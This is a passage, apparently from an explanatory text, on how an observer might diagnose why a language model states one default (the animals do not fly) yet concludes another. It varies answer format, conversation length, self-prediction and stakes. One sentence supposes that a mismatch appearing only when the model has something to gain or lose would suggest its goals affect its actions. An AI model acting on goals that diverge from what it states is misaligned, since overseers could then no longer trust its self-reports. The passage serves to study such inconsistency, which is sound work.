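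The observer could then change one thing at a time. If the mismatch appeared only when the model had to answer "yes" or "no", the answer format would be the likely cause. If it appeared only after a long conversation, the observer would need to compare statements and conclusions from the same point in that conversation. If it appeared only when the observer asked the model to predict its own answers, that would suggest a generic self-description. If it appeared only when the model had something to gain or lose, that would suggest that its goals were affecting its actions. If none of these conditions were present and the model still said that the animals don't fly but concluded that each one does, the simplest explanation would be that its conclusions follow a different default from the one it states.
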